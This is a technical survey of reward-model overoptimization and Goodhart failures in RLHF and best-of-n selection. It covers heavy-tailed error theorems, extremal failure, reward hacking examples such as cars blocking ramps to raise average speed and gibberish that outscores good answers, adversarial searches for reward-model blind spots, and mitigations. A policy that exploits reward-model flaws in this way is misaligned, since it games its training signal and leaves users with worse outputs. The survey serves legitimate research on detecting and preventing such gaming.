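Suppose a response has a score of 10, which is the sum of its true value and an error, and true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If errors have the same distribution, the most likely explanation is a true value of 5 and an error of 5. Suppose instead that errors follow a power law in which an error of 10 is only 16 times less likely than an error of 5. A true value of 5 is still about 270,000 times less likely than a true value of 0, so a true value of 0 with an error of 10 is now about 17,000 times more likely than a true value of 5 with an error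 of 5.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this can cancel the whole benefit of selection. As the threshold t rises,

E[X | X + Z ≥ t] → E[X].

In the limit, the selected responses are no better than the base policy's average. The theorem has four conditions:

- The error Z is independent of the true value X.
- X has a finite average.
- Z is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. When the sum of two such errors is very large, one of them is usually responsible for nearly all of it.
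- The tail of X is sufficiently lighter than the tail of Z. For some p > 1, the ratio t^p · P(X > t) / P(Z > t) goes to zero.

By contrast, Kwa and colleagues proved that the average true value of the selected responses grows without limit as the threshold rises, if the errors' tails fall off faster than any exponential and true value has no upper limit.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* calls regressional failure "by far the most benign" of the four kinds. This is fair when the errors are normally distributed. But the theorem of Kwa and colleagues also concerns a score made of true value plus independent noise, and under the theorem's conditions the entire gain from selection disappears. Regressional failure can therefore remove anywhere from a small part of that gain to all of it.

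If the error in the score is independent of true value, a policy that only reweights responses in favor of higher scores can't have a lower average true value than the base policy. Responses with higher true value are more likely to get high scores, so favoring high scores can't favor worse responses on average. Average true value can fall below the base policy's only if the errors depend on true value or the policy does more than reweight.

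A KL penalty doesn't necessarily prevent the loss. Kwa and colleagues proved that when a heavy-tailed error makes the score heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score but almost no KL divergence from the base policy and no more true value than the base policy. Such a policy behaves normally nearly all the time and very rarely produces a response with an enormous score. One response in a million with a score of ten million would raise the average by ten points. The proof shows that these policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both keep growing.

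Best-of-n can't produce such a policy, because it can't make a response more than n times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, the expected winning score grows only as a power of log n. It also proposes replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi penalty, which penalizes a policy more heavily than KL does for making rare responses much more likely.

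### Weak and strong Goodhart

Several papers examine other kinds of error. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They assumed independent errors and measured the correlation between the proxy and the goal among the highest proxy values. With a bounded goal and exponentially distributed errors, this correlation reaches zero and the goal levels off. With power-law errors, the correlation turns negative, and the goal rises at first, then falls back to the level it had without optimization.

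In the power-law case, a high overall correlation gives little protection. By their rough estimate, selecting fewer than the top 14% of options is risky even with a correlation of 0.99, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

Gui and colleagues reached similar results for best-of-n when true value has a maximum. The table shows what happens as n grows.

| Error in the score | Average true value |
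|---|---|
| Normal, independent | Rises toward the maximum |
| Laplace (exponential tails), independent | Levels off between the base average and the maximum |
| Power law, independent | Returns to the base average |
| Normal, but most variable for bad responses | Can fall below the base average |

A test may end too early to show true value returning to the base average. Gui and colleagues simulated errors from the Student t family, whose tails vary in heaviness. With the heavier tails, true value began to fall before n = 512 at every correlation they tried. With the lightest, it was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. A higher correlation between score and true value delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

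The last row of the table matters more in practice, because real errors probably depend on the response. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose that both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores and that right answers score higher on average, but that the scores of wrong answers vary more. A few wrong answers will then have extremely high scores, and with enough draws one of them will usually win. The turning point is roughly

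n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation, and the subscripts mark correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If right answers lead by one point and the standard deviations are 1.0 and 1.3, the turning point is about 260 draws. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, it is about 7.

Stronger selection can stop raising true value even when the error averages zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is normal with a variance of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when true value is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. A score of 6 then requires either a true value six standard deviations above average or a mediocre response with an error about three standard deviations above average. The mediocre response is far more common, so the average true value of the selected responses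 can't keep growing with the threshold. Kwa and colleagues say this average approaches 0, but it should approach 1, because within the error-prone range, responses with a true value near 1 need the smallest error to reach a very high score.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that when a score's errors depend on the goal, stronger selection can make the expected goal fall without limit. In their construction, the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but their tails are heavier where the goal is worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which the goal falls to its minimum, and falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. This is a single constructed case, but it shows that the heaviness of the tail doesn't determine the harm once errors depend on the goal.

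In their 2025 paper, Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve "strong" for a goal that falls to its minimum and "weak" for one that stays below its maximum. A goal that returns to the base average therefore counts as strong in the 2024 paper but weak in theirs.

### Tails in real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed, as were the Pythia model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

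These results suggest light tails, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible text. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) likewise found that the top 20% of another reward model's scores on mathematics problems fitted a normal curve. Zhang and colleagues cite Kwa and colleagues for heavy-tailed reward scores, but the measurements mostly suggest light tails.

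Both measurements describe the score, but the theorems concern the error. Gui and colleagues measured true value directly, using responses whose correctness a program could check. They tested 13 reward models on each of five tasks, giving 65 combinations, and used 32 responses per prompt. In 59 combinations, the top eighth of responses by score were correct at least as often as average. In the other six, all of which involved writing code, they were correct less often. The spread of the top scores was worse than guessing at predicting where limiting n would help (0.36 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5). The reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy predicted this about as well (0.97) as checking the top responses directly (0.98).

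On the code task, selecting responses with a 7B Starling model, apparently the one Kwa and colleagues had tested, was less accurate than random choice whenever there was more than one response. By 32 draws, accuracy had fallen by 16.5 percentage points. Independent error can't produce this result, however heavy its tail, because best-of-n only reweights responses by score. So the model's errors must have tended to raise the scores of incorrect programs relative to correct ones.

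## Extremal failure: a real correlation that ends outside the training range

Independent noise in a reward model can make selection less effective, but extremal failure can leave a policy worse than it was before optimization. A feature can correlate with quality throughout the training data and stop doing so just outside their range.

### A line that fits until the data run out

Suppose a reward model predicts true value from length alone, using the rule

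score = 0.6 × length,

with length in standard deviations above the average. In this example, unlike the earlier one, longer responses really are better, up to a point. True value equals the score up to a length of 3 and then falls behind it:

true value = 0.6 × length − 0.2 × (length − 3)² for lengths above 3.

True value peaks at 2.25 when length is 4.5. At a length of about 7.9, it has fallen back to zero, the level of an average response, while the score has risen to 4.7.

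The training data contain almost no evidence of this. If lengths follow a normal distribution, only about 0.13% of responses are longer than 3, and fitting a line to all the data gives a slope of 0.5998 instead of 0.6. A more flexible model could fit the bend, but it would have few examples to learn from. Among 100,000 responses, about 135 would be longer than 3, and probably none would be longer than 4.5.

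The exact KL-penalized solution keeps the spread of lengths the same and moves their average to 0.6/β. The KL divergence is half the square of that average.

| Penalty β | Average length | KL divergence (nats) | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.70 |
| 0.133 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 2.70 | 2.05 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 18.0 | 3.60 | 1.60 |
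| 0.067 | 9 | 40.5 | 5.40 | −2.00 |

Best-of-n increases length much more slowly, and would need roughly 300,000 draws for a typical winner to have a length of 4.5. Gui and colleagues proved that a defect in the top fraction δ of scores can hardly affect best-of-n until n approaches 1/δ, which is about 740 here. A test with 50 draws would therefore reveal very little about what happens with 50,000.

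In real reward models, the score may not depend linearly on length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a small network that learns a curved relationship between the two so that developers can remove it. The curve describes only how the score depends on length, so finding where longer responses stop being better requires judgments of long responses.

A response can also leave the training range by having a feature that never varied in training. *From Curiosity to Caution* analyzes a model in which the score's errors come only from such features. In that model, an extremely long response would get the right score if length had varied in training. The line in the length example fails for a different reason, since length did vary in training and only its value is extreme.

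### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

Gao and colleagues ran the main experiment measuring this pattern. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained the reward models under test, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the base policy's gold score to zero. The gold scores then closely followed two formulas:

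best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d).

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the optimization method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the base policy's level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently, returning to the base level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak.

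Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, or a KL divergence of about 6 nats. The formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger reward models had a smaller coefficient b, while the coefficient a stayed nearly constant in reinforcement learning. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

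Gao and colleagues take the gap between the proxy's slope and *a* as the regressional loss. They attribute *b* mostly to extremal failure and interpret its decline in larger reward models as greater robustness.

The formula for reinforcement learning doesn't separate the two kinds of failure so cleanly. Measuring KL divergence in bits instead of nats makes d 1.2 times as large and changes the ratio of a to b for the same curve, but a division between two causes should not depend on the unit. Also, log d is negative when d is below 1, so the supposed loss term adds to the gold score in that range. Gao and colleagues note that the formula probably doesn't hold near zero.

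The best-of-n formula avoids both problems, but it subtracts b·d² from the start, whereas the length example has almost no loss until responses approach the edge of the training data. A real reward model uses many features whose correlations may end at different points, which could smooth the curve, but the fitted formula doesn't identify any of those points.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took up the effect of the amount of preference data, for which Gao's team had found no clean formula. They proved that, in a model with normally distributed true values, no policy can gain more than

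σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true value, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain can rise with the square root of K, as in the earlier experiment, but only up to a ceiling that depends on the data. The ceiling rises very slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by 37%.

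To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They recorded the highest gold score each reward model reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 draws per prompt. A linear function of √(log M) explained 95% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest reward models, log M without the square root fitted about as well.

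These results support the rising part of the curve and help explain the height of its peak, but not the fall that follows. The score that Aouad and colleagues construct in their proof equals the average true value given the comparisons, so a response gets an average score if the comparisons provide no information about it. Optimizing that score further can't lower average true value. But real reward models extrapolate, as the line in the length example does, and can give their highest scores to responses unlike any in their training data.

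### What a fall in the gold score proves

A falling gold score rules out normally distributed, independent noise as the only problem, but it doesn't establish extremal failure. Heavy-tailed or uneven noise can also make the score fall, and so can mistakes about ordinary responses.

Suppose a third of the base policy's responses are polished, a third are accurate and a third are useless. Their reward model scores are 1, 0.8 and 0, but their true values are 0.4, 1 and 0. A random response has an average true value of 0.47. Best-of-2 raises this to 0.56, mostly by avoiding useless responses. Best-of-10 lowers it to 0.41, because it nearly always picks a polished response over an accurate one. True value falls below its starting point even though all three kinds of response are common in the base policy's output.

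Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, also found that true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments on small simulated decision problems such as grids and trees. They generated the true and proxy rewards at random, so this happened without a learned reward model or a training range to leave.

Their geometric explanation is that a policy can usually raise both rewards at first, for instance by dropping actions that are bad under both. Once it has dropped such an action completely, it can't go any further in that direction. It then has to raise the proxy in one of the remaining ways, some of which lower the true reward. In the example with three kinds of response, the policy first drops the useless responses, then replaces accurate ones with polished ones.

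Gao and colleagues also report weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out pairs were about equally robust at n = 1,000, regardless of their size or amount of training data. The held-out pairs came from the base policy, so we would expect this result if ordinary mistakes caused much of the loss. But a model that is more accurate on familiar responses may also extrapolate better.

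Gui and colleagues provide more direct evidence with an experiment that changes only how familiar the input is to the reward model. They generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and had reward models score the same answers in different formats. When the Tulu reward model was given both question and answer, accuracy peaked at n = 64, with no statistically clear fall afterward. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had fallen 6 percentage points by n = 256.

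The unfamiliar layout, rather than the missing information, seems to have caused most of the fall. When the researchers kept the usual question-and-answer layout but masked the question, the fall was only 0.8 points, which could be chance. The larger fall was the only clear one among the 16 original combinations of reward model, task and format, so unfamiliar input doesn't always have this effect.

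Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, changed the reward model's training instead. They paused reinforcement learning at intervals and retrained the reward model on the old preference pairs, giving each pair the weight

[π(preferred) · π(rejected)] / [π₀(preferred) · π₀(rejected)],

where π is the current policy and π₀ the base policy. Pairs that the current policy would be likely to write count for more, so the reward model fits them more closely. In the length example, weighting individual responses in this way would reduce the slope from 0.6 to 0.44 once the average length had reached 3. At an average length of 4.5, the slope would be about zero, and the policy would have no further reason to write longer responses.

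The resulting policies did better on a summarization task and a chatbot task than policies from standard training. Ackermann and colleagues collected no new labels or responses, so the gain suggests that part of the problem was the reward model's poor fit to the current policy's responses. This supports the extremal explanation, although reweighting could also correct a reward model's mistake about ordinary responses once the policy produced those responses more often.

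The method can't help much when the policy has moved far away. With an average length of 3, a few very long responses get nearly all the weight, and 100,000 responses carry about as much information as 12 unweighted ones. Flattening the weights can reduce this problem, but it makes the correction only partial.

### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking for proxy rewards that correlate positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

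One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, commutes are shorter when the average speed is higher. But the optimized policy had the self-driving cars block the highway's on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then moved freely, which raised the average speed, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

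The definition excludes proxies that were bad from the start. If someone rewards the opposite of what they want, a poor result is expected and doesn't count as reward hacking.

However, the correlation is between quality and the whole score, not between quality and the feature that the policy exploits. Suppose a reward model measures quality well but adds ten points for a phrase that occurs in one response in a billion. The bonus would hardly change the correlation, but an optimized policy could learn to write the phrase every time. This would count as reward hacking of a correlated proxy, even though the phrase was never correlated with quality.

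The definition also doesn't require the policy to leave the training range. In the example with polished, accurate and useless responses, the score correlates at 0.68 with true value. A policy that writes only polished responses has lower true value than the base policy, so it meets the definition even though such responses are common. In the traffic simulation, by contrast, human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues found that their optimized policies usually reached situations very unlikely under the base policy, so most of their cases look extremal.

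Their threshold also requires more than a fall from the peak. In the length example, true value drops from 2.05 to 1.60 as the average length rises from 4.5 to 6. The policy is still much better than the base policy, so this drop would not count as reward hacking.

### Staying near the base policy

If correlations fail far from the base policy, an obvious remedy is to stay close to it. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower bound on the result:

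true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

with both gains in standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² is another measure of the distance between two policies. It takes the ratio of the new probability to the old one, subtracts 1, and averages the result over what the new policy does. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. An output that has become a million times more likely therefore contributes about a million to the chi-squared average but only 13.8 to the KL average, before weighting by how often it occurs.

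The guarantee quickly stops holding. The next table shows the correlation needed for the bound to rule out a loss when a policy picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of the base policy's responses and the scores are normally distributed.

| Responses kept | Proxy gain | χ² | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 9 | 0.81 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 99 | 0.96 |
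| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 999 | 0.994 |

Selection may work well at lower correlations, as it does when the errors are normally distributed. But the correlation alone can't guarantee it.

The policy in this table is a *quantilizer*, an idea Jessica Taylor published in 2016. A quantilizer that keeps the top 10% can make any response at most ten times as likely as before. If one base response in 10,000 is disastrous, at most one in 1,000 will be after selection, however wrong the reward model's scores are. But the policy loses any gain from always choosing the best of that 10%. *Soft* best-of-n, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* recommends, also weakens selection. It draws n responses and picks one at random, giving higher-scoring responses better odds.

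Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on both measures of distance, applying each to either actions or occupancy. A penalty on *actions* limits how much the policy's behavior in each situation differs from the base policy's, while a penalty on *occupancy* limits changes in how often the policy reaches each situation. The distinction matters for long tasks, where many small changes in behavior can add up. For example, a policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly too little insulin each time can stay close to the base policy in its actions while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that writes a single response, the two penalties are equivalent.

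The table shows the median true reward for each penalty at its best strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Best penalty tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
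| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Each of these penalties prevented the collapse, and most of the benefit came from having a penalty at all. For the chatbot, the chi-squared divergence penalty did best, but its lead of 0.13 over the usual KL penalty is smaller than the variation between KL runs.

Without a penalty, the chatbot's true reward dropped far below the base policy's. This also helps diagnose the failure, because independent noise can't cause such a drop if training only favors higher scores.

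Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, started from the same definition but trained the policy against the worst true reward that the correlation allows. They derived a tighter bound:

true gain ≥ r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

For the policy that writes only polished responses, the older bound allows a loss of up to 0.172 standard deviations of true value. The newer bound allows a loss of up to 0.162, which equals the actual loss. Both bounds rule out a loss under the same condition, so the correlations in the earlier table don't change.

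This approach also shows that a correlation places no limit on the true reward in situations that the base policy never reaches, so the worst case there is arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the earlier method still entered such situations because the network that estimated the distance from the base policy had not trained for long enough. Longer training greatly reduced the problem. Their own policies had similar true rewards to those of the earlier method and better worst-case rewards. They also point out that the strength of the penalties in the earlier study was chosen by looking at the true reward, which a developer usually can't do.

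A KL penalty may only stop the policy early. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and a stronger penalty made the policy stop sooner along the same curve. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance, so it widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The result is consistent with the length example, where β determines the average length but the line remains wrong beyond 3.

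### Fresh labels

Collecting new preferences on the current policy's responses can correct the line. In the length example, refitting it to responses with an average length of 4.5 would give a slope of about zero. Reweighting the old data is meant to give the same slope, but it relies on the few very long responses in the original set.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. They assumed that training proceeds in k rounds of equal distance d/k, that the distances add up, and that a and b stay the same after each round of new labels. Each round then adds (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), and the total is

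d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

Relabeling therefore adds b·d·log k to the gold score, or about 1.4 times b·d with four rounds. The term with a does not change, so any regressional loss in it remains. This assumes that a is constant, which the experiments did not test. New labels could also help the reward model measure quality better, which would reduce regressional loss.

The assumptions become implausible at the peak of the curve, because they imply that each round could add as much to the gold score as the first, so four rounds would quadruple the highest reachable score. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

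In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF, with new preferences on 1,000 prompts in each round. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. With only the first round of labels, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence, although the policy still overoptimized slightly. The gains began to level off after three rounds.

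Pooling the labels from every round worked best, but a pooled dataset is also larger, and more data reduces overoptimization anyway. Reward models trained only on labels from the latest round are a more informative comparison, because they had no more labels than the first reward model and still prevented the collapse. So the source of the labels mattered as well as their number, as the extremal explanation predicts. But new labels on a policy's responses would expose a blind spot just as well, so this result doesn't prove that the reward model had learned a real correlation.

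The starting point of each round also mattered, and restarting from the base policy was the most reliable. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous policy, it often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, even with a better reward model. This is a problem for the assumption that distances add up across rounds, because the policies that accumulated distance did worst.

New labels can also target the errors. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, started with a human-written reward function and asked for preferences between the optimized policy's behavior and that of a reference policy. They then trained a correction to add to the reward. Their method kept the correction small where the original reward agreed with a preference. Where it disagreed, the method mainly lowered the reward for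 the rejected behavior instead of raising it for the preferred one.

On simulated tasks including traffic, pandemic and glucose control, this took far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. A few local corrections were often enough, as we would expect if the original reward was sound over most of its range and wrong mainly where optimization had taken the policy.

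## Exploits with no apparent basis in the data

A reward model could plausibly learn to reward padded and flattering answers, because they are exaggerated versions of answers that people do write. It is much harder to explain why one would give gibberish a high score. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to find text that no reader would accept as an answer but that reward models score above good answers.

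They tested two reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. The Llama version ranked first on the RewardBench 2 test set. The text consisted of repeated word fragments from several languages, mixed with punctuation and programming terms. For comparison, they also scored GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts and some sequences of random tokens.

| Average score | Llama-based model | Qwen-based model |
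|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Gibberish, search A | 33.6 | 16.9 |
| Gibberish, search B | 43.8 | 14.8 |

Between 93% and 100% of the gibberish texts outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 26-point lead means odds of about 200 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish. No set of human labels is large enough to support such odds, so the high scores must come from extrapolation.

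An ordinary chatbot would be very unlikely to produce such text during training. If each of the text's 2,048 tokens is e times less likely under the base policy than a token of an ordinary answer, the whole text is e^2048 times less likely. With a penalty β of 0.1, a reward 26 points higher multiplies its relative probability by only e^260, so the exact KL-penalized solution would almost never produce it. The result is mainly useful as evidence about what reward models learn.

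Ordinary training does produce milder oddities. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a policy to write short stories that a reward model scored highly. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Science fiction may have won more votes in the preference data, or the word may just have happened to raise this one network's score. Counting how often the word appears in preferred and rejected stories would help distinguish these explanations, but the same check is not available for gibberish, which has no single feature to count.

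### Piled-up features or blind spots

One explanation is that each piece of the gibberish did predict quality. Programming terms, for example, might be more common in preferred answers to coding questions. If each occurrence added 0.1 points, 400 of them would add 40. The correlation would have held for a few occurrences but ended long before 400, just as the correlation between length and quality ends for extremely long answers.

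The other explanation is that the preference data contained nothing like this text, so it barely constrained the text's score, and the network's weights happened to make the score high. A second training run on the same data, starting from different random weights, might score the same text very low.

Under both explanations, the overall score is an extremal Goodhart failure, because it tracks quality on ordinary answers but not on gibberish. The two explanations differ on whether the features behind the score ever predicted quality. Gorton and Lewis's superposition account falls between them, since the gibberish could activate real features in combinations that never occurred in the data.

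The low score of random tokens rules out the idea that reward models give high scores to anything unfamiliar. It also means a developer who tested a reward model on random text would find nothing wrong. But it doesn't favor either explanation. A random sequence of 2,048 tokens from a vocabulary of about 128,000 contains few repeats, so no feature accumulates. A blind spot could be so rare that a few hundred random sequences would almost certainly miss it. Kwa and colleagues had earlier searched another reward model and found only small gains from strange text, so the weakness may vary between models or depend on how thorough the search is.

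Zhang and colleagues ran a more informative test by truncating the gibberish from search A at every 256 tokens and scoring each version on the Llama-based model. The average score moved up and down, and after 1,792 tokens it was only about 7. The last 256 tokens raised it above 30. If each piece of text added a fixed amount, the score would have climbed steadily, so this result is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation that many features add up to a high score.

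Cutting the texts short doesn't settle the question, though, because a reward model usually computes its score at the last token. The search had optimized the texts at their full length, so cutting them may have removed an ending that the score depended on. Removing 256 tokens from the middle instead would separate the effect of length from that of the ending. Shuffling the scraps would be another easy check. If the score held up, it would have to come from the scraps themselves and not from their order.

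### Do exploits transfer between reward models?

Whether an exploit passes the transfer test depends on what the two reward models share, including the language model they were built from.

| Second reward model | Exploits that should still work |
|---|---|
| Same data and pretrained model, new random seed | All except the blind spots of one training run |
| Same data, different pretrained model | Those based on patterns in the preference data |
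| Different data, same pretrained model | Those inherited from pretraining |
| Different data and pretrained model | Those based on patterns common to most preference data or most language models |

Zhang and colleagues searched separately against their two reward models and did not report how each model scored the text found by searching against the other. The two models belong to the same series but were built from different pretrained models, so this comparison would take little compute and tell us a good deal about where the gibberish's score comes from.

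Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) came closest to a full transfer test in *Helping or Herding?*, though with less bizarre outputs. They pretrained a language model five times, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. From each version they trained five reward models on the same preference data. These 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. At the largest model size, accuracy on pairs of Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

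They then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries and scored its picks with the other models. The picks beat a random summary by an average of 2.21 points when scored by the model that picked them, 1.96 when scored by models with the same pretraining, and 1.68 when scored by models with different pretraining. So 11% of the apparent gain disappeared when only the last stage of training changed, and 24% when the pretraining changed as well. For replies by a chat assistant, with best-of-32, the losses were 11% and 19%.

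The part that disappears includes both blind spots and the ordinary noise that causes regressional failure. The part that remains includes real improvement and any errors that all the models share. Transfer can't separate the real improvement from the shared errors without a measure of true value.

Pretraining evidently matters even when only its random seed changes, so it should matter more when the pretrained models come from different companies. In experiments by Christian and colleagues, the difference in values between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models narrowed with more preference data, but mostly removing the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after that many pairs. An exploit that works on two Llama-based reward models may therefore come from Llama rather than from the preference data.

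### Searching for disagreement

Some blind spots are specific to a single training run. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* finds them by searching for responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores low. In one experiment, the two models shared the same pretrained model and training data, and differed only in the random order of that data. For every test prompt, the search found a response that the target model scored above average and that a larger gold model scored about two standard deviations or more below average.

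By comparison, ordinary optimization rarely reached the blind spots, at least in this experiment. A policy trained normally against the same reward model, for three times the optimal duration, produced such a response on only 1.3% of the prompts. Its outputs were often good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

The researchers also attacked three leading reward models, and people agreed that the response the model favored was worse in 79% to 100% of the pairs they judged. One model rewarded responses that repeated the prompt, another tolerated nonsense in the middle of a long text, and the third gave high scores to text without punctuation. Attacks on the first model transferred weakly to the others, and attacks on the other two, both from Nvidia's Nemotron series, did not transfer between them. But the search selected responses that a second reward model scored low, much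 as Nakkiran's attack on image classifiers did. This selection reduces transfer, so we can't infer from this result how often exploits found in ordinary training would transfer.

Some exploits transfer without an obvious basis in the labels. In the chat data that Eisenstein and colleagues used, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies contained lists. When they trained policies against five reward models with different pretraining, lists spread to roughly half the replies for three of the five. The same happened when they trained against the average of all five scores.

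Lists may have been preferred on some kinds of question and rejected on others, leaving no overall difference. Or the models may have inherited a bias toward lists from their pretraining text, which came from the same collection. Separately trained models can therefore share an error that a simple count of the preference data would not predict. When an exploit transfers between models, that is good evidence against an error specific to one training run, but weak evidence that the models learned the pattern from the preference data.

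### What ensembles cancel

An ensemble is a group of models whose scores developers combine. If an exploit works on only one member, the other members' lower scores can offset it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five small reward models on identical data with different random seeds. A gold model supplied the labels, and in one version of the experiment a quarter of the labels were flipped to imitate disagreement among people. When they scored each response by the lowest of the five scores, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models, the gold model's score did not fall even when they picked the highest-scoring of 12,500 responses. With noisy labels, the gold score did eventually fall when they used the plain average. In reinforcement learning, preventing a fall also required a small KL penalty.

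All five models were trained on the same data, including the same wrong labels, so the ensemble could only remove errors that depended on the random seed. Those errors seem to have caused most of the overoptimization in this artificial setting.

Ensembles were less successful on human preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model to compare best-of-64 summaries with the base policy's. Summaries picked by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90.0%. But the larger model had learned from the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. Reinforcement learning against the ensemble with different pretraining still doubled the length of summaries, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly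 longer than rejected ones.

A little algebra explains why. Suppose the error of reward model j is c + u_j, where c is an error that all the models share and u_j is its own, independent of c and of the others. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that with J models of equal accuracy,

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1) / J,

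where disagreement is the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean. Adding models shrinks only the part that comes from u. A policy can still exploit all of c.

Afrin and Shihab estimated that four real reward models together reduced error only as much as 1.5 independent ones would. If further models had equally correlated errors, even an unlimited number would reduce error only as much as 1.8 independent ones. However, they measured errors against another reward model, and they prove that noise in that model is indistinguishable from a shared error, so the true numbers could be higher.

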